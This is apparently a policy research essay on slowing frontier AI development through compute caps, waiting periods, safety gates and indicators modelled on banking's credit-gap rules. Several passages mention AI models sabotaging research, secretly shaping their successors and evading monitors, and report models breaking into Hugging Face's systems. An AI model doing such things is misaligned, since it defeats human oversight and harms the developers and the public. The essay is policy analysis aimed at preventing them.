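|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
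| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer work that feeds into training counts towards the capabilities total, so that total falls from 66% to 20%. The figures are illustrative and don't describe a real company.

Each disclosure would explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include none of it only about 4% of the time, but if the share were 2%, that would happen more than half the time. For the check to work, readers would also have to recognise capabilities research from the company's own description of it.

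At first, companies could include these accounts in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law. Dean and Larsen want to move them as soon as possible into financial reports, or place them under a regulation with serious penalties. Executives and directors who could be liable for a false figure would have a strong reason to check it themselves.

An outside auditor would verify the accounts, but Dean and Larsen say the basic method isn't robust enough to prove that a company has slowed down. They worry most about research on compute outside the company and about capabilities work filed under another heading. Both can happen without anyone lying, as teams learn which label causes them less trouble. They think auditors could use additional measures to keep the error to about 6%, even if a company was trying to cheat. If that means 6% of all its compute, a company that reported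 15% could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap allowed.

The boundary between safety and capabilities remains a problem here too. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This broad definition makes cheating harder, but it also makes useful safety research with a commercial side benefit compete with ordinary capabilities research for space under the cap. Officials would probably need to allow some exceptions, and companies would then try to fit more of their work into them. Dean and Larsen expect many hard cases, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as nothing outside it can greatly improve capabilities.

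In a post accompanying the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that almost any method of pacing would benefit from such accounts. A rule that slows development has to reduce an input or make companies use their inputs less efficiently, for example by keeping a model's reasoning readable to humans. A company could cheat on either kind of rule by ignoring it on some of its chips and hiding what those chips were doing.

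Officials could count staff as well as compute. Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. Outsiders can count transfers more easily than they can judge what people do in their new jobs. But as AI takes over more of the research, moving people will slow a company less.

### Waiting periods

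A waiting period weakens the feedback in recursive self-improvement, while a compute cap slows research whether people or AI models are doing it. A company that has waited long enough may still make a very large advance, so a waiting period isn't strictly a speed limit.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes and responds to Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period. Companies would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to draw a line between mundane tasks that companies have used AI for years to do, such as writing code to filter data, and a model building its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which might one day be possible and which he thinks no company should allow.

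Anthropic's staff must wait 14 days before using a new model for research meant to make future models more capable, but they may use it for safety and security work immediately. Amodei describes this wait and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal is much stricter. Companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In June 2027, for instance, they could use only models from September 2026 or before. Westover's preferred stopgap is a six-month wait, or a complete ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research.

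The same wait has a larger effect when progress is faster. If the usefulness of new models for research doubled every year, a nine-month-old model would be about 60% as useful as the newest one. If it doubled every three months, the older model would be an eighth as useful. Lifland and colleagues hope this will appeal to people who doubt that AI will accelerate dramatically, since the rule would be a small burden if the doubters are right.

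A long wait could also let the public use a model before its developer uses it to build the next one, so outsiders would see what it could do while there was still time to respond. And it would delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to serve the model's own goals.

To enforce a waiting period, an auditor has to know when a model was finished and what the company has used it for since. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers a detailed design for establishing when a model was finished. A company saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. For each checkpoint it wanted to use, it would send the auditor a hash, which is a short code calculated from the model's exact contents. The company couldn't later substitute a different model, because the code wouldn't match. For a set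 number of days after sending the hash, the company could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Legislators might start with 10 days and move gradually to 90, partly because some faults in more capable models take longer to appear.

A company could try to escape the rule by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a new frontier model. Under annawang's design, the auditor would compare each checkpoint with the last model that had completed its wait, so small steps would add up. The company could continue training during the wait. Banning training during that time would give it a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and improved methods would pile up unused until the wait ended. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a particular incident, such as an attack by another model.

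Checking what people do with a model is harder. If an engineer asked a new model to improve software that both customers and researchers use, the auditor would have to decide whether that counted as AI research. An exemption for safety work makes the decision more difficult. Also, if the wait applies only inside the company, other developers can use the new model for AI research as soon as it is on sale.

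In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguish waits that apply only inside a company from uniform waits that also apply to outside users. They also consider a freeze, under which no model above a fixed level of capability may do AI research, however old it is. A freeze prevents a company from getting more powerful models for AI research just by waiting, but it requires someone to measure capability accurately enough to tell which models are above the limit.

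### Safety gates and monthly risk budgets

A gate makes further development depend on safety instead of time or compute. Amodei wants a law that requires companies to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and has government or licensed testers examine the model. If a model crossed a set level of capability and the company's safety and security hadn't improved to match, the government could block its training or use. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

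In a stricter version, a company has to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that a particular model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. Outside auditors examine the argument, and if it doesn't convince them, the company must stop until it has dealt with their objections. Under IFP's conditional proposal, crossing a threshold would trigger an input limit, which is milder than a halt.

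Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security can keep up. According to Parekh, the pause will last until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse. This protects the public from misuse of those models but doesn't stop Anthropic from using them to build more capable ones after 14 days. The pause could therefore have the opposite effect to the nine-month rule, since AI researchers inside the company could use models that the public has never seen.

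The AI Futures Project's August proposal also included a gate that officials could adjust by degrees. Several independent assessors with access similar to an employee's would estimate the probability that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to stay below a limit, for example 1% a month. A company could meet the limit by slowing down, choosing a safer design, improving its monitoring or withdrawing a model that had behaved badly.

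The 1% figure comes from a hypothetical case. Lifland and colleagues suppose that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to surpassing top experts at nearly every mental task, and that there would be a 75% chance of AI irreversibly taking control. They think good regulation might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together create a 42% risk, if the risks are independent.

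But regulation is supposed to make the process take longer, and a monthly limit allows more total risk the longer it lasts. If the same three companies took 30 months, the total risk would be 60%. To keep it at 40%, the limit would have to fall to slightly less than 0.6% a month. A risk budget for the entire period would avoid this problem, but officials would then need to know roughly how long the period would last.

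Even 40% is extraordinarily high. Lifland and colleagues note that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. They suggest 1% might be achievable under competition with China, but expect companies to find even that difficult. The estimates would also be hard to check. A company whose true risk was 3% a month would still have about a 70% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and its assessors might take such a year as evidence that their estimates were right.

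Companies would also try to persuade the assessors that their models were safe. They wouldn't need to falsify anything, because a gate depends on expert opinion and the company would know far more about its model than the assessors would.

### How much time would each limit buy?

The AI Futures Project has used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effects of four limits. Larsen and Dean give the estimate for the cap, and Lifland gives the other three.

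| Limit | Estimated delay | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research capped at 15% of compute | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", or runaway improvement of AI by AI | Starts in January 2027 |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model |
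| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones | Stays in force throughout the takeoff |
| Six-week delay to the first stage of training | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and he calls the estimates for the 60–90-day wait highly uncertain. Larsen and Dean describe theirs as rough. All four estimates in the table also come from one group, which would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, so they are weaker evidence than four independent estimates would be. The order of the limits is more believable than the exact delays. Under almost any plausible assumptions, a cap that removes most research compute should slow a company much more than a two-week wait would.

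Amodei's legal waiting period would probably achieve less than the table suggests. Lifland generously assumes that it covers every incremental improvement, while Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. Anthropic's 14-day wait delays the frontier only if its competitors also wait or are too far behind to overtake it.

Anthropic's six-week training delay looks surprisingly weak. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no security incident had caused it and that Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Six weeks may well hurt a company in a close race, but its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the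 training run should start from a better position. Lifland thinks 2–3 days slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Even so, the delay's main value is probably the security work Anthropic does during those weeks.

None of these delays would be enough by itself if the AI Futures Project is right about the danger. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely fail to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to build a more lasting system. Lifland believes reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risk very small, so he has less reason to want a long delay.

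### Compute caps or safety gates?

Supporters of gates argue that a compute cap slows everything, whether or not it is dangerous. A company with a good safety record has to slow down as much as a careless one, and gains nothing by choosing a safer design. A gate can also respond to a specific fault. If a company catches a model secretly trying to shape its successor, the best response is to withdraw the model until the problem is fixed, not to cut research compute by a few more percentage points.

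Lifland and colleagues also calculate that a constant percentage cap gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. They argue that time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. A gate would do little at first and slow companies most near the dangerous levels. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger also prefers blocking the internal use of risky models to reallocating compute, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

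Westover thinks it is a mistake to wait until the danger is close. He compares gates to driving at full speed towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes might work more slowly than expected. A company can also create danger before it uses a dangerous model, because thieves might steal its methods and build the model themselves. A gate that covers only the company's use of its own models would not address that risk. Rivals also have little reason to trust a promise to stop in the future, whereas a company that slows down now has shown that it will accept the disadvantages.

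Westover's more serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to show that a highly capable model is safe. Safety cases would therefore depend on improvised judgements, made under strong pressure to let development continue. He expects auditors to approve dangerous models, which would make the public more confident without making it safer. He also sees a smaller risk that gates would hold companies back for too long, and that regulators would favour some companies over others. A compute cap gives officials fewer opportunities for favouritism because every company gets the same percentage.

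Both sides see a role for risk assessment, and they disagree mainly about whether auditors can judge these risks well enough now. In August, Lifland and colleagues called risk limits probably the ideal form of regulation, but warned that they would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run competently. Westover still wants risk assessment to inform the pace, but objects to relying on today's methods. Supporters of gates have not shown that auditors can judge the risks well enough, so the case for starting with a cap or a waiting period is stronger.

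The timing argument is also weaker against a throttle than against a constant cap, because officials could start with a loose cap and tighten it as models became more dangerous. They would still have to recognise the danger and act in time, as they would with a gate.

According to elifland and romeo, there is little difference between caps and waiting periods. They slightly prefer caps, which slow research immediately, but think the best policy would combine the two, since a waiting period has more effect later. They would support whichever was clearly easier to introduce.

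Gates could then be an additional restraint. A company that failed a safety assessment would have to stop using the model, while one that passed would remain under the same compute cap and waiting period, so an auditor's mistaken approval would remove only one of the protections. The drawback is that even a company with a convincing safety case would have to wait, at least until the assessments had a good enough record to rely on.

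## Which indicators could set the limit?

The best indicator for an AI throttle would show how far the capabilities of frontier models have moved ahead of the safeguards against them. No regulator has such a measure yet, so officials would probably have to base the limit on the growth rate of capabilities at first, and tighten it further once models reached certain absolute levels of capability. They shouldn't copy the credit-to-GDP gap, because an AI version of it would stay at zero as long as AI advanced at a steady rate, however fast. But they can learn a lot from how economists tested the gap.

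### Testing an indicator against past crises

In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) compared about a dozen candidate indicators, including credit, GDP, money, share and property prices, bank profits and the cost of borrowing. Their data covered 36 countries and went back to 1960 where possible, and they dated 49 banking crises. They tested each indicator by imagining a regulator who raised an alarm whenever it passed a threshold. An alarm was true if a crisis began within the next three years and false otherwise. They used a three-year window because vulnerabilities build up visibly but nobody can predict when a crisis will start.

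To see how the scoring works, suppose a regulator has nine past readings of an indicator. Four of them (4, 6, 9 and 12) came shortly before a crisis, and the other five (1, 2, 3, 5 and 7) came in calm periods. With a threshold of 5.5, the indicator catches three of the four crises (75%) and gives a false alarm in one of the five calm periods (20%). The noise-to-signal ratio is the false alarm rate divided by the share of crises caught, or 27%. A lower ratio is better, and an indicator that gave alarms at random would score about 100%.

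With a threshold of 8, the false alarm disappears and the ratio falls to zero, but the regulator misses half the crises. The ratio therefore favours indicators that rarely give an alarm. To avoid this, Drehmann and colleagues considered only thresholds that caught at least two thirds of crises.

Another method scores an indicator across all thresholds at once. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of crises caught against the share of calm readings that raise false alarms, at each threshold. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for a useless one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen reading from before a crisis is higher than a randomly chosen calm one. In the example, this is true of 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the area is 0.85. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, recommended this measure because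 it doesn't depend on how officials weigh missed crises against false alarms.

The credit gap had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio of any candidate that caught enough crises. Drehmann and colleagues had data on it for 36 of them:

| Alarm when the gap exceeds | Crises caught | False alarms | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 38% | 43% |
| 6 | 75% | 21% | 28% |
| 10 | 67% | 11% | 16% |
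| 14 | 42% | 5% | 13% |

Joining the points for the seven thresholds tested gives an area under the curve of roughly 0.84. This estimate is generous, because a single alarm at any time in the three years before a crisis counted as predicting it. Credit growth minus GDP growth came second, with a ratio of 23%. GDP growth had a ratio of 60%, and bank profits and losses did worse. Some of the credit gap's false alarms were less wrong than they look, since they came more than three years before a real crisis.

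*Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2013) found that the credit gap gave the best warnings at long horizons, while the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, gave the best warnings as a crisis came closer. An AI regulator may similarly need a slow indicator for planning and a faster one for the months before a dangerous jump in capabilities.

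### How the cost of a missed crisis moves the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the scores don't measure. Suppose that one reading in ten comes before a crisis, and that missing a crisis does five times as much harm as a false alarm. Out of 100 readings, a threshold of 10 misses about 3.3 of the 10 crises and gives about 10 false alarms. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, the total is 5 × 3.3 + 10, or roughly 26. A threshold of 2 misses only 1.1 crises but gives 34 false alarms, for a total of about 40, so the higher threshold is better in this example.

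If a missed crisis is instead 20 times as harmful, the threshold of 10 gives a loss of about 76 and the threshold of 2 gives 56, so the regulator should use the lower one. If it is only twice as harmful, the best threshold is 14. Above about 50 times, the regulator would do better to assume that a crisis is always coming than to use any threshold in the table. As Drehmann and Juselius point out, acting in every period amounts to setting a permanent minimum requirement.

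An AI catastrophe could be permanent, so a regulator who thinks one is reasonably likely should choose low thresholds and keep some limit in force even when no indicator has crossed its threshold. By the same reasoning, a regulator who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely has grounds to oppose a strict limit. If one period in a thousand were dangerous instead of one in ten, false alarms would account for almost all the expected harm from errors, unless missing a dangerous period was enormously more harmful than a false alarm.

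### Testing without a record of disasters

Officials can't test an indicator against past AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. They could use near misses, such as the Hugging Face incident, but a handful of events is too few to justify a threshold. Drehmann and colleagues had the same problem with the price of insuring banks' debts against default, for which their data covered four crises. An alarm that went off when the price fell below 0.2% a year caught all four, while one set at 0.05% caught none.

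Regulators could check whether an indicator predicts smaller events that happen often. If its reading this quarter doesn't help predict next quarter's scores on tests that developers haven't seen, or the number of serious security failures, it is unlikely to warn of anything worse. This is a weaker test than the banking one, since an indicator might predict ordinary progress well and still miss a sudden takeoff.

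Simulation could help with the sudden cases. Analysts would generate many artificial histories, some in which AI research speeds up sharply and some in which it levels off, and count each indicator's true and false alarms. The results would depend on the assumptions of whoever wrote the simulations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that experts hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automation may not settle their dispute. It also thinks an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Regulators should therefore test each indicator on simulations from both sides, and prefer one that does tolerably well on all of them to one that does very well under only one set of assumptions.

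Experts who disagree about the future may still agree on what to do if a specific event occurs. IFP hopes that concrete thresholds would make such compromises possible. A sceptic who expects AI progress to level off gives up little by accepting a limit that tightens only if progress continues.

### Compute and benchmarks

Compute is the easiest indicator to measure, and it gives the earliest notice, because companies order chips and build data centres long before they train a model on them. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010.

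For several years, training compute was also a good guide to capability. Researchers found "scaling laws" that roughly predicted a model's performance from the compute and data used in its initial training, when it mostly learns to predict text. Lawmakers relied on this relationship. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶.

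*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why the link between training compute and ability has weakened. Developers began to improve models by letting them reason for longer when answering a question, which uses compute after training. Two copies of a model with the same training compute can therefore have very different abilities. Initial training also needs ever more text, and the supply is limited. One estimate puts the world's stock at around 300 trillion tokens (small pieces of words), and leading models at the time used about 15 trillion. Several companies had also reportedly been disappointed by their largest training runs.

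Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. IFP notes that outsiders know little about how the compute used for this turns into capability. Better methods further weaken the link between compute and capability. A count of all the compute a company uses for training, research and running its models would still show officials how much progress is possible in the next year or two, but not how much has already happened.

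Benchmarks measure capability more directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many of them into one score, which allows comparison of models tested on different benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues suggest using a similar index to adjust the compute shares in their proposal. They would add private tests and give most weight to risky abilities, especially automating AI research.

As of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speedup, so a limit tied to changes in the pace of its index would not have changed. Such an index is useful for spotting a change of pace, but a ten-point rise doesn't show whether a model has learned to do something dangerous. The index also needs a constant supply of harder tests as models approach full marks on existing ones. Scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from the low single digits to nearly full marks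 in about two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published research, rose from about 20% to nearly full marks in fifteen months.

### The length of tasks

METR's measure uses a more natural unit, time. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest software tasks that a model completes in about half of its attempts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about four minutes for the company's best model of March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later, and 12 hours for one a year after that. METR put the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

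An estimate that ends in "or more" is a serious problem for a regulator. METR said this model was near the limit of what it could measure without creating new tasks. To establish that a task takes 100 hours, people have to spend 100 hours doing it, so the measure becomes slower and more expensive as models improve.

Published estimates of the trend also differ a great deal. Anthropic says that task length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. IFP, writing two months later, still gives seven. Task length grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months, but only a little over threefold if it doubles every seven. Officials could reach quite different settings from the same measure depending on which years they included, so the rule would have to specify the period in advance.

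Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) objects more broadly that forecasters mostly extend trends in things that are easy to measure, when they want to know how close AI is to doing AI research itself. The article proposes a new way to track this. Its title refers to O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

For a throttle that aims to restrain recursive self-improvement, this would be the most relevant indicator, but the available figures are hard to reconcile. Anthropic gives several:

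| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Researchers' own estimates of their output with AI, compared with none | 4 times (median of 130 staff, March 2026) |
| How much faster Claude made a program that trains a small AI model | 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months |
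| How often Claude suggested a better next step than a researcher had taken | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and it expects the staff's fourfold estimate to be somewhat high too. The 52-fold result comes from one narrow task with a clear goal, on which a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Another copy of Claude judged the results for the last two measures. For the last measure, Anthropic chose 129 moments when the researcher had gone off course, so the 64% result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers in general.

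Productivity can rise much more than the pace of AI progress. If AI writes code eight times as fast but researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments, models won't improve eight times as fast. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That estimate is closer to what a regulator needs than any figure in the table, but it covers only one company and depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Tadepalli, for example, objects that much of the speedup came from extra compute.

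Outsiders could do better with more data. IFP lists measures that companies could publish, including how often people review the AI's work, how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. US federal and state laws require almost none of this, and IFP wants disclosure to remain voluntary. A throttle couldn't rely on voluntary disclosure, because a company that expected bad figures to tighten its limit would stop publishing them.

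### Incidents and safeguards

Counting incidents appeals to people who distrust forecasts, because it relies on things that have already gone wrong. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute reported similar but less elaborate cases. These reports are alarming, but officials can't calculate an incident rate from them. IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of Congress also introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal models.

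Incident counts, like bank losses, can stay low while risk is growing, even if companies report every incident. Few loans go bad during a boom, and a company may have few incidents until its models become capable enough to cause serious ones. The count also rises when companies monitor more carefully, so using it to set the limit would penalise the most careful companies. Regulators would have good reason to tighten a limit at once after a severe incident, but not to loosen it because the count is low.

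Measures of safeguards are the least developed. Mehta proposes weighted testing hours and a robustness score, and Anthropic's account suggests other measures. In its first weeks, an Anthropic project used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities, and the company says that defenders used to struggle to find flaws but now struggle to fix them fast enough. Officials could count the serious flaws still unfixed after 30 days. To assess monitoring inside AI companies, they could have evaluators plant examples of sabotage and record how many the monitors catch. Anthropic reports one test of this general kind, in which an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website.

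### Mehta's Capability Surge Index

Mehta designed this index to do for AI what the credit gap does for banks. It mainly measures how fast Effective Compute-at-Risk (training compute multiplied by autonomy and reach) has changed recently, summed across the most important AI companies. It also includes two faster signals: whether models have crossed thresholds for dangerous capabilities that officials set in advance, and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. The index would measure change over a period of a few weeks to a few quarters.

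Nobody has calculated the index, and Mehta gives no formula for combining its parts. The main part also uses the moving scale for autonomy and reach. If every company's models advance at the same rate, that part measures little except the growth of training compute, which has become a poor guide to capability.

Mehta concedes that the index can't be used to tell a real acceleration from companies racing or copying each other's ideas. But he argues that the credit gap can't be used to tell a dangerous boom from healthy financial development either, and that a common number is valuable because officials then have to justify their decisions in public. Still, a regulator could defend the credit gap on its record, which is two thirds of past crises caught with 11% false alarms. The new index has no such record. Until it has passed at least the weaker tests, officials should treat it as a subject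 for discussion and not as a suggested setting.

### Why a copied credit gap would stay at zero

The Capability Surge Index at least measures a rate of change. A literal copy of the credit gap would measure how far capability was above its own trend, so it would miss progress that was rapid but steady.

Economists usually take the logarithm of a quantity that grows by a percentage, because constant percentage growth then becomes a straight line. Let y be the logarithm of some measure of capability. If capability grows at a constant rate g, then yₜ = a + gt, where a is the starting value of y. The filter used to calculate the credit gap finds the trend that minimises the sum of squared distances between the trend and the data, plus λ times the sum of squared changes in the trend's slope.

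If the trend follows the data exactly, the first sum is zero. The second sum is also zero, because the trend rises by g every quarter and its slope never changes. Any other trend does worse. It differs from the data in at least one quarter, which makes the first sum positive, and the second sum can't offset this because a sum of squares can't be negative.

The trend therefore equals the data and the gap is exactly zero, whatever the values of g and λ. A measure that doubled every four months would have the same zero gap as one that doubled every ten years. This also holds when the trend is estimated only from past data, because the data up to any earlier date still form a straight line.

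Leaving out the logarithm would produce the opposite fault. Steady percentage growth curves upwards, so the latest reading would always be above the trend. The gap would grow with capability and eventually pass any fixed threshold, even if progress was slow.

A gap in logarithms widens when growth speeds up, but the effect fades. Suppose task length doubles every seven months for four years and every four months after that. *Measuring the Credit Gap* finds that, with the Basel value of λ and the usual amount of data, the filter is almost the same as fitting a straight line, so the effect is easy to estimate. The gap would be about 0.7 doublings one year after the change and would peak at about 1.2 doublings four years after it, when task length would have grown about 4,000-fold since the change. The gap would then decline, even though task length would still be doubling every four months.

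Ignoring steady growth makes sense for credit, because that growth may only reflect a developing financial system. But steady AI progress can leave evaluators, legislators and hospital IT departments further behind each year, because they don't double their speed every few months.

### Growth, level or distance?

The growth rate is the simplest replacement. It would register a four-month doubling time for as long as that pace lasted. In banking, credit growth relative to GDP did only slightly worse than the credit gap, and *Re-anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Gonzalez, Marinho and Lima, 2017) proposed basing the buffer on growth in the credit-to-GDP ratio. AI progress comes in jumps as new models are released, so officials would need to average growth over perhaps a year to stop the limit from changing with every release. However, a slowdown would loosen the limit even if existing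 models were already too dangerous for their safeguards.

The absolute level of capability doesn't have this disadvantage. Officials could decide, for example, that the limit tightens once models can carry out a month-long research project alone. But they would have to know which level is dangerous, and since capabilities rarely fall, the limit would rarely loosen. It would gradually become a ban unless officials kept raising the levels that trigger tightening, and they would need some other reason to raise them.

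The distance between capabilities and safeguards provides that reason. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* asks whether safety research and defensive uses of AI would keep up with dangerous capabilities, and an indicator of distance would be an attempt to measure this. A limit based on it would allow fast progress when protection was improving equally fast, and would give companies a way to earn a looser limit.

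To subtract monitoring from capability, officials need to measure both in the same unit, which could be task length. Evaluators could measure the longest tasks on which a company's monitoring reliably catches a model that is trying to sabotage the work, and compare them with the longest tasks the model can do. If the model can do 16-hour tasks and monitoring is reliable only up to 4 hours (an invented figure), capability is two doublings ahead. If the length of tasks the model can do then doubles three times a year, and the length that can be reliably monitored doubles twice, the gap grows by one doubling a year.

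This covers only the danger of models acting against their developers. For cyberattacks, officials might compare how quickly AI can turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack with how quickly hospitals and utilities install the fix. Each other danger would need its own pair of measures, and the limit should follow whichever pair shows the worst result, because good monitoring inside an AI company doesn't protect a hospital from cyberattacks. For some dangers, including engineered viruses, a convincing measure of the defences may take years to develop.

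A regulator that had to begin in 2027 could use the growth rate of a capability index with private tests, plus a few absolute levels that tighten the limit automatically. It could replace the growth rate with distances as they became available. Drehmann and colleagues preferred a single indicator because it was transparent and combining indicators added little. AI regulators have less reason to trust any single number, but they could keep the system understandable by publishing the setting each indicator implies and adopting the strictest.

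### An illustrative rule

The Basel formula raises the buffer in a straight line between two thresholds, and an AI rule could lower a company's research compute in the same way. The settings below are invented to show how such a rule would work.

Let D be the distance between capability and monitoring, in doublings. At a lower threshold of 1, a company may use up to 60% of its compute for capabilities research. At an upper threshold of 5, it may use 15%. In between:

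permitted share = 60% − 45% × (D − 1) ÷ 4

Each extra doubling reduces the share by 11.25 percentage points. The last column below uses Tadepalli's equation to estimate how fast research would go if the company kept its research labour and total compute the same.

| Distance (doublings) | Permitted share | Research chips, out of 100,000 | Research speed, compared with a 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|
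| 1 or less | 60% | 60,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 48.75% | 48,750 | 91% |
| 3 (midpoint) | 37.5% | 37,500 | 81% |
| 4 | 26.25% | 26,250 | 69% |
| 5 or more | 15% | 15,000 | 54% |

Because the slope is gradual, a small change in the indicator causes only a small change in the limit, so a company gains little by staying just below a threshold. However, research doesn't slow in proportion to the cut in compute. The first half of the cut slows research by about 19%, and the second half by another 27 percentage points. Officials who wanted an earlier effect would need a limit that falls steeply at first instead of in a straight line.

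The rule would stop the distance from growing but wouldn't close it. Suppose again that at full speed capability doubles three times a year and monitoring doubles twice, and that capability slows in proportion to research. The distance keeps growing until research has slowed to two thirds of full speed, which happens at a permitted share of about 24%. By then, capability is a little more than four doublings ahead, and it stays there. In practice, errors in the measurements and delays in acting on them would push the distance above or below that point.

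Four doublings would mean that models could do tasks 16 times as long as those on which anyone could reliably catch them cheating. Officials who found that unacceptable would have to lower both thresholds or speed up improvements in monitoring, for instance by requiring companies to use the freed compute for that purpose.

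## How much error and gaming can the indicators bear?

An AI throttle can work with quite inaccurate indicators if officials use them to recognise large changes rather than to calculate an exact limit. It can tolerate much less gaming, in which companies distort an indicator because their limit depends on it. Comparing several indicators reveals some honest errors, because these often go in both directions, but a company that games its indicators pushes them all towards a looser limit.

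### How wrong the credit gap was at the time

Officials who set a capital buffer have to estimate the trend in credit without knowing what will happen next. In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Federal Reserve economists Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) calculated the American credit gap for each quarter from 1980 to 2010, first using data up to that quarter and then using data up to the end of 2010. With the Basel Committee's smoothing parameter, the two figures typically differed by 5.4 percentage points, almost as much as the gap usually varied. In 27% of quarters, one figure was above zero and the other below.

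If a regulator measures a gap of 6, with an error of up to 5.4 points either way, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.6 to 11.4. The Basel formula gives a buffer of zero at the bottom of that range and the full 2.5% at the top.

Better statistics would not have helped much. For 63 of the quarters, Edge and Meisenzahl also had the figures that officials saw at the time, and later corrections to those figures explained little of the difference. Most of it arose because new data changed the estimate of the past trend. Waiting a year would not have helped much either. The first year of new data typically moved the gap by only 1.5 points, so most of the error would still have been hidden when banks' twelve months' notice ran out.

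Edge and Meisenzahl then imagined a regulator who raised an alarm whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its past range. The regulator would have caught 91% of the quarters that were in the top tenth according to the final figures, but only 40% of the alarms would have come in those quarters.

The credit-to-GDP gap gave one false alarm at the end of 2001, just as the United States was leaving a recession. If regulators had responded by requiring two percentage points more capital, banks would have been $24 billion short and would have cut lending by an estimated $45 billion to $141 billion. The higher estimate assumes that banks also wanted an extra point of capital for safety. In that case, lending would have shrunk over the next year instead of staying flat. Edge and Meisenzahl concluded that the gap was a poor basis for policy, though they didn't estimate the benefits of the extra capital.

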